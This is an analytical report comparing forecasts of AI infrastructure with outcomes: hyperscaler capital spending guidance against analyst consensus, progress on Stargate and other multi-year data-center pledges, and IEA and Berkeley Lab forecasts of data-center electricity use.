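The dollar shortfall in analysts' estimates roughly doubled each year, but spending ran seven or eight months ahead of those estimates each time. Because the analysts were forecasting only a year ahead, they missed more than half of the growth. The professional forecasters on Metaculus were 1.8 years behind in their forecast of training compute for 2025, but they were forecasting three years ahead.

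Analysts repeatedly expected growth in capital spending to slow. In the third quarter of 2025, the companies' spending was 75 percent higher than a year earlier. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts then expected growth to slow to 49 percent in the next quarter and 25 percent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies spent 84 percent more than a year earlier.

Assuming each January that spending would grow at the previous year's rate would have been more accurate than the analyst consensus in two of the three years. This rule would have given $377 billion for 2025 and about $718 billion for 2026, each within 10 percent of Vanguard's figure. For 2024 it would have given $149 billion, which is further off than the consensus, because spending had just fallen. Analysts were right to expect a recovery in 2024, but it was less excusable to expect the same 20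 percent growth again in 2025, after spending had grown 56 percent in a year.

In December 2025 Goldman Sachs compared AI investment with telecommunications investment in the late 1990s, which at its peak was a larger share of the economy than AI investment was in 2025. It calculated that the hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match that peak, and said their spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus by as much as $200 billion. It presented these as possible outcomes, not as its forecast. Both spending levels were much closer to the $777 billion now expected than the consensus was.

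### How companies set their guidance

Capital spending guidance starts as a budget, and the finance chief then publishes a range. In its October 2022 results, Meta introduced its 2023 outlook by describing how it was setting that year's budget, including which teams would grow and which would shrink. A company that announces $30 billion of spending can do a lot to meet that figure by approving or canceling projects, or by moving an order from December to January. People forecasting a benchmark score or the size of a competitor's training run don't have this control over the outcome.

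Companies also know what they have already agreed to buy. According to Fitzgerald, at the end of September 2026 Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. These run over many years and include energy and inventory as well as data centers, but a company with such contracts can be much surer than an outsider that its spending will rise the following year.

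Companies only partly control their capital spending, because they cannot spend money on servers that suppliers fail to deliver. In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its expected spending for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion and attributed the change to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Goldman Sachs had argued in December 2025 that supply bottlenecks or impatient investors were more likely to limit spending than a shortage of cash. Such a delay lowers one year's total and may raise the next year's, even if the company's plans have not changed.

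Prices also affect total spending. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers made up the rest. If servers and networking equipment became 10 percent more expensive, Google would have to spend 6.5 percent more to install the same computing capacity. To estimate the revenue that the companies need, Goldman Sachs assumes that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $42 billion, and it tests costs from $34 billion to $51 billion, according to Zhao Ying (2026), in *How Can the "Capital Gap" of "AI's Second Phase" Be Filled?*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The same building program would cost 50 percent more at the top of that range than at the bottom, so a forecaster could correctly predict the number of new data centers and still misjudge the spending by a wide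 margin.

Companies may also set guidance low on purpose. By late 2025 investors had become more selective about AI spending. Goldman Sachs found that they were moving out of companies that borrowed to fund it, and Meta's share price fell after the October results in which it raised the bottom of its range. This gives finance chiefs a reason to start with a modest range and raise it when they also have good results to announce. Meta's pattern from 2024 to 2026 fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the company simply underestimated demand.

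### Why analysts stay close to guidance

Analysts have little information about data-center budgets beyond what the companies tell them, so most of their revisions follow the companies' quarterly results. The consensus for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion during one round of results in the autumn of 2025. It rose again when the companies gave their guidance for 2026. By 10 February 2026, Buchbinder reported that analysts expected more than $600 billion from the five companies, even on a financial-year basis that gives lower totals.

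Even analysts who expected more spending than their peers did raised their forecasts most after the companies announced their plans. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Tech*, a report for CreditSights, had projected about $600 billion for 2026 in November and $620 billion in January, then raised the figure to $750 billion within a few weeks, after the announcements.

A January consensus goes out of date within weeks, when the companies issue their guidance. Until then, analysts have only the previous year's third-quarter results and some vague remarks about the year ahead, and they seem to assume growth of 20-odd percent. That was sensible before the boom, since spending had grown 21 percent in 2022.

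The published consensus may not reflect what investors expect. Goldman Sachs had a higher forecast than the consensus for 2027, and Zhao reports that the bank considered its own figure closer to what professional investors actually expected. If so, investors had already learned to adjust the published estimates upward, and the errors in the table overstate how surprised they were. Analysts also have little to gain from a bold estimate of capital spending, because being wrong alone is probably worse for a career than being wrong with everyone else.

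### Which was the better forecast?

A fair comparison of guidance and consensus should use figures from about the same date. Meta's January or February guidance range allows this for three years, though it covers only one company while the consensus covers the whole group. The table compares the growth each implied with actual growth.

| Year | Growth implied by Meta's guidance | Meta's actual growth | Growth implied by consensus for the group | Group's actual growth |
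|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19% | 40% | about 20% | 56% |
| 2025 | 59% | 84% | about 20% | 73% |
| 2026 | 74% | 94% (October guidance) | 27% | 87% (estimate) |

In early 2024, Meta predicted its own capital spending no better than analysts did. Its guidance implied almost the same growth as the analyst consensus. Knowing its own budget was of limited use because Meta later changed it, and its spending rose by about twice as much as planned.

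A year later, the guidance was much more informative. Meta planned to increase its spending by more than half, while analysts expected the group's spending to grow by about 20 percent. Applying Meta's planned growth rate to the whole group would have given a forecast of about $380 billion for 2025, which was $36 billion too low, compared with $127 billion for the analysts' estimate.

The comparison for 2026 is stricter because it covers several companies separately. Chalfin and Pugh report that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave guidance above the consensus. The guidance was also above CreditSights' own estimates, which were already much higher than the consensus. All three companies have since raised their guidance, so each company's first figure was closer to the spending now expected than the consensus was just before the announcement.

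Company guidance was more accurate than analyst estimates in 2025 and 2026. In 2024 the two were about equally poor. They are much less distinct once a company has published its guidance, because analysts move their estimates to match. The best forecast of early 2026 was Chalfin and Pugh's in February, which started from the new guidance and went higher. They projected $750 billion, 3 percent below Vanguard's current estimate.

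### Spending in 2026

The underestimates continued in 2026. The table gives Fitzgerald's record of the four companies' guidance for the calendar year. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate because the company plans by financial year.

| Company | January | July | October | Change in midpoint, January to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | +10% |
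| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | +11% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | +12% |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | +21% |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | about +13% |

The three companies that gave guidance in January raised it by similar proportions, 10 to 12 percent. They run different businesses and set their budgets separately, so a shared cause is more likely than three separate misjudgments. Higher demand for AI computing and higher equipment prices would both increase spending, and the totals do not separate their effects.

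The consensus estimate rose much further. In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put it at $794 billion, about 50% above December's $527 billion.

The year's result could still differ from the October guidance. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend another $205 to $225 billion to reach the combined range, about as much as they spent in the third quarter. Meta had spent $85.8 billion and needs to spend at least $49 billion more, 41 percent above its record third quarter. Alphabet needs to spend 23 to 42 percent more than in the third quarter. Amazon and Microsoft could together spend about a quarter less than in the third quarter and still meet their figures, although this may be partly because Fitzgerald's count of Amazon's results includes finance leases.

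If Meta does not make such a jump, its spending will fall below its guidance range for the first time since it cut its plans for 2023. Meta (2026) raised the bottom of the range from $125 billion to $130 billion in July, after spending $31.1 billion in the second quarter, and raised it by another $5 billion in October. Meta probably would not have raised its minimum twice in four months unless it expected large deliveries before the end of the year.

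### Estimates for 2027

Analysts again assumed that growth would slow in 2027. *AI's Ammunition Is Far From Exhausted!* (Long Yue, 2026), also on Wallstreetcn, reports that the June 2026 consensus for 2027 was about $920 billion, which implied that growth would slow from 84 percent in 2026 to 22 percent. Goldman Sachs called the estimate too conservative and gave a base case of $1.1 trillion and an extreme case of $1.4 trillion.

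The consensus took about three months to catch up. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported that in September the consensus was $1.1 trillion and Goldman Sachs had revised its estimate to $1.2 trillion. According to Zhao, the consensus for 2026 and 2027 combined has risen 66 percent since January, from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion.

Analysts still expect growth in capital spending to slow, but a year later than they did before. In Vanguard's series, the consensus rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. Their estimates have been too low three years in a row and could easily be too low again.

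However, there is more reason to expect a slowdown now than in 2024. Free cash flow, the money a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, came to $62 billion for Fitzgerald's four companies over the twelve months to September 2026. That was 70 percent less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. When Goldman Sachs judged in December 2025 that cash was unlikely to limit spending, the companies could still pay for their data centers out of their earnings. To keep growing at the recent rate, they would have to borrow heavily, and lenders and shareholders would have more say in how much they spend. S&P Global considers this shift from cash to debt, before the investments have paid off, the main risk of the build-out.

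Amazon said in October that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its spending to increase significantly. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars.

### How much of the spending is for AI

All of these totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. That share is only a rough guide to Amazon's AI spending, because some of the cloud money pays for ordinary computing and some of the other $27.6 billion may be for AI.

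Companies could not easily separate AI spending from other capital spending even if they wanted to. Meta designed its new data centers to handle both AI and other work, and it uses AI to choose which posts and videos people see. Buying a server to rank videos is arguably AI spending, although the server is not used to train a large language model.

Goldman Sachs analysts believe that nearly all of the increase in spending since 2022 has gone to AI, so they approximate AI spending by subtracting the 2022 level from the total. The table does the same with Vanguard's totals and, in the fourth column, with the consensus.

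| Year | Spending above the 2022 level | Share of the total | Amount implied by consensus | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $82 billion | 34% | $26 billion | 3.2 |
| 2025 | $257 billion | 62% | $130 billion | 2.0 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $618 billion | 80% | $368 billion | 1.7 |

By this measure, analysts underestimated AI spending in 2024 by a factor of three, compared with 1.3 for total capital spending. Most of the 2024 total was ordinary spending, which was easy to predict, so the error in the total understated the error in AI spending, the part that was growing. The two error factors moved closer together as AI came to make up most of the total.

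Subtracting 2022 capital spending from a later year's total gives a poor estimate of AI investment in the early years. The result for 2023 is negative because spending fell below the 2022 level, yet the companies were certainly buying AI chips that year. The method also understates AI investment, perhaps by tens of billions of dollars a year, because the 2022 level includes some AI spending. Meta alone accounted for almost half of the group's increase in 2022, and some of that probably paid for the "AI discovery engine" behind its video recommendations. The understatement matters much less for 2026, because 2022 spending equals only a fifth of that year's total.

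The hyperscalers' totals also leave out much AI investment. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment worldwide will be about $1 trillion in 2026, roughly $200 billion more than the consensus estimate for the hyperscalers' capital spending. Its figure includes other American companies and companies in Asia and elsewhere, and excludes spending unrelated to AI. The United States accounts for $581 billion of it. Goldman Sachs got similar results from two other methods, one based on suppliers' profits and the other on government and trade statistics.

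## Stargate and other announced multi-year building plans

Companies' capital spending guidance covers a year at most. Some AI companies have announced building plans that run for four years or more. These plans involve far larger totals, and the companies don't regularly report progress on them. The best known is Stargate, a plan to build data centers for OpenAI. By November 2026, 22 months into the four-year plan, OpenAI had signed contracts for more than the planned capacity, but only about an eighth of that capacity was running at Stargate's own sites.

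### What the partners promised

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Announcing The Stargate Project* that a new company would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first equity would come from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and from OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. At the White House that day, President Trump called it "$500 billion at least", according to Just Security.

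Work on the first Stargate site began before the plan was announced. Data Center Dynamics reported that this site was probably Oracle's project in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. Land clearing there began in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record based on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements.

Six months after the announcement, the venture had completed no data-center deals and was cutting its near-term goals, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gil's *OpenAI and Softbank’s $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling*. Heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* noted that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. That July the two companies made their own agreement for up to 4.5 gigawatts (GW), worth more than $300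 billion over five years. Builders measure data centers by electric power, and a gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor.

SoftBank's share of the cost shrank accordingly. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a review of the seven US sites, Epoch AI expected Oracle to own the hardware at five sites and SoftBank to own it at the other two, which have at most 1.5 GW of the more than 9 GW planned.

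The target also changed. The January 2025 announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but in September OpenAI (2025) described the January promise as a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". By April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described the commitment as securing 10 GW by 2029 and gave no dollar amount.

The two targets are equivalent only if a gigawatt costs $50 billion, as OpenAI's executives estimate. Epoch AI's figure for Abilene comes to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that reaches the computers), or about $26 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other uses. At the lower rate, 10 GW would cost about $260 billion, so OpenAI could reach the new target with little more than half the money in the old one. But Epoch AI seems to use the same rate for every site, so its figure may miss unusual costs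 such as Abilene's own gas-fired power plant.

### How much of the plan exists

A data-center plan can be announced, contracted, financed, under construction or operating, and Stargate's size varies greatly depending on which stage is counted. The construction row gives the full planned capacity of unfinished sites where work had begun, including parts where construction had not started.

| Stage | What it requires | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
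|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company names an amount or a capacity | $500 billion, 10 GW | $500 billion, 10 GW |
| Contracted | Signed leases or purchase agreements | about 7 GW | over 10 GW, plus a lease on a 10 GW campus |
| Financed | Investors or lenders supply the money | Spread across partners | Spread across partners |
| Under construction | Visible work on the site | about 8 GW | about 8 GW |
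| Operating | Chips installed and running | 0.3 GW | 1.2 GW |

The stages don't always come in this order. Work in Milam County, Texas, began in the third quarter of 2025, but OpenAI (2026) didn't announce a 1.2 GW lease with the site's developer, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, until January 2026.

OpenAI had expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it announced that it had passed 10 GW, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days, so it probably had about 7 GW at the end of 2025. It was up to four months late by its September forecast and more than two years early by the 2029 date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that "secured" meant OpenAI had signed contracts, and that Stargate had become a brand for all of OpenAI's data-center plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute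 goal* reported that the total included 2 GW from Amazon. Amazon was not one of the original partners. In August, OpenAI added the 10 GW lease, also with SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

Financing is the hardest stage to check because OpenAI's partners do most of the borrowing and building. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, mostly for computing, but it had no debt and its own capital spending for the quarter was $46 million. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, one of the few direct investments on record.

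All the operating capacity in the table is at Abilene, where two of eight buildings were running at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six, with 618 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW including cooling. Oracle's 618 MW is the firmer figure because Epoch AI inferred the opening date from the pace of earlier buildings. The whole campus cost an estimated $31.2 billion, which is 6 percent of $500 billion and less than a third of the sum the partners planned to deploy immediately. These figures leave out capacity that OpenAI rents elsewhere, such as from the cloud company CoreWeave, and money that partners have already spent on unfinished sites.

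Satellite images show construction better than operation. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI counted four Abilene buildings as operating, partly because they looked complete. Days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, which meant only two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its estimate, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started operating in late May. But they still weren't online in June, three months after the date in their building permits, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-center projects.

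### Which dates were feasible

Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and the whole campus took about 29. Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time as Abilene, and it passed 1 GW in March 2026, a little under two years later. Meta broke ground on a 1 GW site in Lebanon, Indiana, in February 2026 and expects to open it at the end of 2027 or in early 2028 (Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026)). A fast developer can therefore open a first building in little more than a year but needs about two years to reach a gigawatt.

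The table applies this to dates that OpenAI and its partners gave in 2025.

| Promise | Time allowed | Feasible when made? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene complete in 2026 | Up to 31 months from land clearing | Yes | Probably complete in November 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio, operating in 2026 | 15 months at most | Only for a small first building | Some cleared land in April 2026 |
| Up to 1.5 GW at Lordstown and Milam County | 18 months | No | Nothing running at Milam in July 2026 |
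| First gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips in the second half of 2026 | 15 months at most | Only at a site already well under way | Not at Abilene, which uses older chips |
| 10 GW by 2029 | Four years | Yes, if most sites started by 2026 | Most sites due in the last quarter of 2028 |

OpenAI wrote only that the two sites "can scale" to 1.5 GW over 18 months. Epoch AI expects Milam County to reach its full 1.2 GW only at the end of 2028, and thinks Lordstown, mainly a server factory, will have no more than 0.3 GW. The July status comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. The Rubin date comes from a letter of intent between OpenAI and Nvidia, in which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each of 10 GW was deployed (OpenAI (2025)).

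The 2029 date was feasible but leaves almost no room for delay, because the four years end in January 2029 and five of the seven sites are due in the quarter before that. At the largest Texas site, in Shackelford County, nothing was running in July 2026 (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*). Construction was well under way by October, but the developer's power supplier did not receive a permit for enough gas engines to run the campus until 19 November (Thomas 2026, in Cleanview's newsletter). In March, a state agency in New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for another 2.2 GW site.

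In May 2026, FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* forecast that OpenAI would have about 2.2 GW in operation by the end of 2027. If that is right, OpenAI's partners would have to switch on almost 8 GW in 2028 to have 10 GW running on time. They switched on about 0.9 GW at Abilene in 2026.

### Pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia

Three other large pledges from 2025 can be compared with spending. The table divides each pledge evenly over its years, which makes spending in the early years look low because spending normally builds up over time.

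| Claim | Amount per year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, $500 billion over four years | $125 billion | $7.8 billion of operating capacity | $23.4 billion more |
| Meta, $600 billion through 2028 | $150 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion (guidance) |
| OpenAI, $1.4 trillion over eight years | $175 billion | $9 billion on research computing (projected) | – |
| Jensen Huang on four companies' spending | $600 billion | $416 billion for five companies | $720–740 billion for four (guidance) |

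Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the $600 billion figure at a White House dinner in September 2025. A live microphone then picked up his remark to Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief later said the figure was the "total envelope" of US investment plans through 2028, including business operations (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). In November, Meta (2025) described it as money for AI technology, infrastructure and workforce expansion.

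Meta is on course to meet Zuckerberg's $600 billion pledge. If the period began in 2025, when capital spending was $72 billion, that spending alone would reach the total by growing about 52 percent a year. It is growing about 94 percent in 2026, so growth of about 24 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 would be enough. Some of that spending is outside the United States, but the pledge also covers operating costs that capital spending excludes. Press accounts can overstate the pledge. In January, Fortune (2026) described it as another $600 billion over two years, which would require more than $450 billion in 2027.

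Meta's pledges for single sites are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a capacity of 5 GW, so the pledge works out to about $10 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Cleanview's figure of $9 billion to $11 billion for a building without chips. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI uses, the same campus would cost $250 billion.

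OpenAI's total changed several times within a year. In autumn 2025, press reports put its deals at about $1 trillion for more than 20 GW (The Decoder, *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*). By late October, Altman was speaking of 30 GW for about $1.4 trillion (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, 2025). A week later he wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (Bort, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*, 2025). The investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035, including an estimated $350 billion for a deal with the chip company Broadcom that had no public financial terms.

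In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a company presentation from July put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, but warns that the two figures may cover different things. Much of the apparent cut in February came from the target's shorter period. Five years at the earlier pace of $175 billion a year would cost $875 billion, close to July's figure. OpenAI expected revenue of only about $36 billion in 2026, so it can't spend at that pace without partners' money and very fast growth.

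In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August, chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that capital spending by "just the top four hyperscalers" had doubled in two years to $600 billion a year. He was describing current spending rather than forecasting it, and his claim was wrong. On the same call, Nvidia's finance chief gave $600 billion as the total for all data-center investment "from the cloud to enterprises". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims $600B in annual capital spending* (2025) compared Huang's figure with company guidance and analysts' estimates, which came to between $400 billion and $450 billion even with Oracle included. Nvidia replied that the figure referred to the whole industry.

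Huang also understated the growth. In Vanguard's series, the hyperscalers' capital spending rose 2.7-fold from 2023 to 2025. The four companies' guidance for 2026 is well above $600 billion, so his number was about a year early. On the same call, he forecast $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure over five years, which already looks low. Analysts' estimates for the hyperscalers alone total more than $5 trillion for 2026 to 2030, though that includes some spending unrelated to AI.

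### Publicity or planning

Critics think companies choose these figures to win political support and attract capital. OpenAI announced Stargate on the second day of Trump's term, and S&P Global's analyst note *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) said this took advantage of a "political publicity frenzy". Zuckerberg's remark to Trump suggests politics influenced his number too. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". Some of those commitments have since proved optional. OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway.

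Defenders of the plans can point to Abilene, where Crusoe finished the first two buildings 12 months after construction of the buildings themselves began, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. When a company abandons an expansion, the capacity is not always lost. Microsoft, for example, took over the Abilene land that OpenAI gave up. Zuckerberg argued that wasting "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be less harmful than building too slowly, which suggests that he meant to spend the money.

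So far, the defenders seem to have been right about Meta, while Stargate remains undecided. Meta could pay for most of its plan from its own revenue, and its spending is ahead of the pace the plan required. Stargate depends on several companies raising money for one customer. The size of the announcement was also a poor guide to who would build first. When Amazon's campus for Anthropic passed 1 GW in March 2026, it had about five times the capacity then running at Abilene.

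## Data-center electricity forecasts against observed load

Developers describe the size of a campus such as Abilene in gigawatts, the power it can draw at one moment. Most forecasts give data centers' annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, and the United States uses about 4,000 TWh a year in total.

No one meters all the world's data centers. The main estimates come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Both calculate electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, so even their figures for past years come from models. Both also publish forecasts, so, like Epoch AI, they partly evaluate their own forecasts. Company reports are a limited check. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026)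 puts the combined electricity use of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, 20 percent more than in 2023, but the IEA inferred Amazon's share from its water use.

### Forecasts from before the AI boom

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the Forbes article *Dig More Coal – the PCs Are Coming* that the internet used about 8 percent of US electricity. They thought the digital economy could be using half of the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the calculation and found that the 8 percent estimate was about eight times too high, partly because Huber and Mills had assumed far too much power for each computer.

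US data centers roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, according to *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the Berkeley Lab study that Congress requested. Growth then nearly stopped, and from 2014 to 2016 data centers used about 60 TWh a year, around 1.5 percent of US electricity.

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a similar mistake in their 2015 global forecast, *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. They expected data centers to use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, with a best case of about 1,100 TWh and a worst case of about 7,900 TWh. Use would have to grow about 44 percent a year from its 2025 level to reach their central figure. The IEA now expects 945 TWh in 2030, below even the paper's best case, despite an AI boom that Andrae and Edler did not foresee.

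Eric Masanet and colleagues explained in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020) that forecasts of data-center electricity use had failed because they assumed a fixed amount of energy per unit of computing. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centers grew more than sixfold, while their electricity use rose only about 6 percent, to 205 TWh. Companies had moved their work from small server rooms to large cloud data centers, which had better cooling and kept their servers busier. New servers also did more computing per watt and drew less power when idle.

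Extending the flat trend would also have produced a wrong forecast. Berkeley Lab slides hosted by the Environmental Law Institute show that, after the early doubling, the lab's researchers asked whether use would double again by 2011. In 2016, after years of almost no growth, they asked whether it would stay flat to 2020. Neither happened. Servers with GPUs became numerous enough to matter in 2017, and by 2023 US data centers used 176 TWh, almost three times as much as in 2016. Koomey and Masanet, who had spent years correcting exaggerated forecasts, co-wrote the 2024 report that projected further steep growth.

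### The IEA's world forecasts

In January 2024, the IEA published a forecast of data-center electricity use that many news reports quoted. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, a summary of its *Electricity 2024* report, data centers used 460 TWh in 2022 and could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. The 2026 figure was close to the top of the IEA's range, which was 620 to 1,050 TWh with a central figure of just over 800 TWh, according to the passage reposted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024).

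These totals include cryptocurrency, which later IEA figures leave out. Data Center Frontier's *IEA Study Sees AI, Cryptocurrency Doubling Data Center Energy Consumption by 2026* gives cryptocurrency's share as 110 TWh in 2022 and about 160 TWh in 2026. Subtracting it leaves 350 TWh for data centers in 2022 and about 640 TWh (range roughly 460 to 890 TWh) in 2026.

The IEA now estimates that data centers used 360 TWh in 2023, 416 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Growth of 14 to 17 percent in 2026 would bring the total to about 560 TWh. On that basis, the central forecast for 2026 was about 14 percent too high, or about ten months early. The headline figure of 1,000 TWh was 50 percent too high after subtracting cryptocurrency.

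Almost all of the error in the central forecast came from its starting point. The IEA expected electricity use to grow 16 percent a year from 2022, and its later estimates show that use grew 16 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. But if use was 360 TWh in 2023, it was probably well below 350 TWh in 2022. *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA* (Jones, 2024) reports that in July 2024 the IEA forecast that data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, would use 1.5 to 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2026. The share was slightly more than 1.5 percent in 2025, so the 2026 share should fall in the lower half of that range.

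The IEA published its next major forecast, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025. Its central scenario, summarized in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, had data centers' electricity use growing about 15 percent a year, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. At that rate, they would have used 477 TWh in 2025. The IEA estimates that they used 485 TWh that year, 2 percent more.

A year later, the IEA left its central scenario almost unchanged. It described its two low scenarios as "largely unchanged" too, but it raised its 2035 figure for slow AI adoption by about a third. In 2025, it projected that data-center electricity use in that scenario would level off at about 700 TWh in 2035, while its 2026 tables show 942 TWh.

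### AI's share of the growth

AI accounts for most of the recent growth in data centers' electricity use but less than half of the total. The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centers, which have many servers built for training and running AI models, rose 50 percent in 2025. It expects their use to triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. These figures imply that they used about 103 TWh in 2024 and 155 TWh in 2025. Use by all other data centers rose 5 percent, from about 313 to 330 TWh.

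A forecast of no growth in AI's electricity use would therefore have been only 11 percent too low for the 2025 total. In 2024, ordinary capital spending similarly hid much of the analysts' error about AI. AI's limited share of data-center electricity use also helps explain why total use rose only 17 percent in 2025 while the large cloud companies' capital spending rose 73 percent.

The central scenario for 2030 depends on growth slowing sharply. In it, AI-focused data centers triple their electricity use in five years, which is about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. If they kept growing at 50 percent a year, they would reach the 2030 figure in 2028.

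The IEA expects a slowdown because of physical limits. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Memory is the tightest constraint on chip supply, and the IEA cites analysts who think memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Developers have avoided some of these limits, for example by generating their own power, and the IEA says that growth after 2030 could be higher than it expects.

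The IEA's earlier forecast for AI alone is hard to score. According to Data Center Frontier, the agency calculated that the 100,000 AI servers Nvidia shipped in 2023 would use 7.3 TWh a year, and expected AI's demand to grow at least tenfold by 2026, which implies at least 73 TWh. AI-focused data centers used about twice that in 2025, but the 2025 figure also covers cooling, storage and the ordinary servers in the same buildings. And because the forecast gave only a minimum, almost no amount of growth could show that it was too low.

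### Forecasts for the United States

The United States has the most data centers and the most forecasts. Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of the country's electricity. They set every uncertain quantity to its lowest plausible value for the low end and to its highest for the high end.

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update of the study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the earlier projection. They estimate that use grew 22 percent in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and will grow 29 percent in 2026, to about 302 TWh. The 2026 figure is a projection because their shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025. At a constant growth rate, the earlier projection would give 254 to 360 TWh for 2026, so the new figure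 would move use from the bottom of the range to near its middle. Their new central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is also near the middle of the old range.

The IEA's first forecast of US data-center electricity use was too low. S&P Global (2024) reported that the IEA expected use to rise from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026, less than 7 percent a year. By the IEA's later estimates, use grew about 21 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The forecast is only about 14 percent below Berkeley Lab's figure for 2026 because its starting figure was too high. The IEA now estimates that US use was 154 TWh in 2023, below its earlier figure of 200 TWh for 2022.

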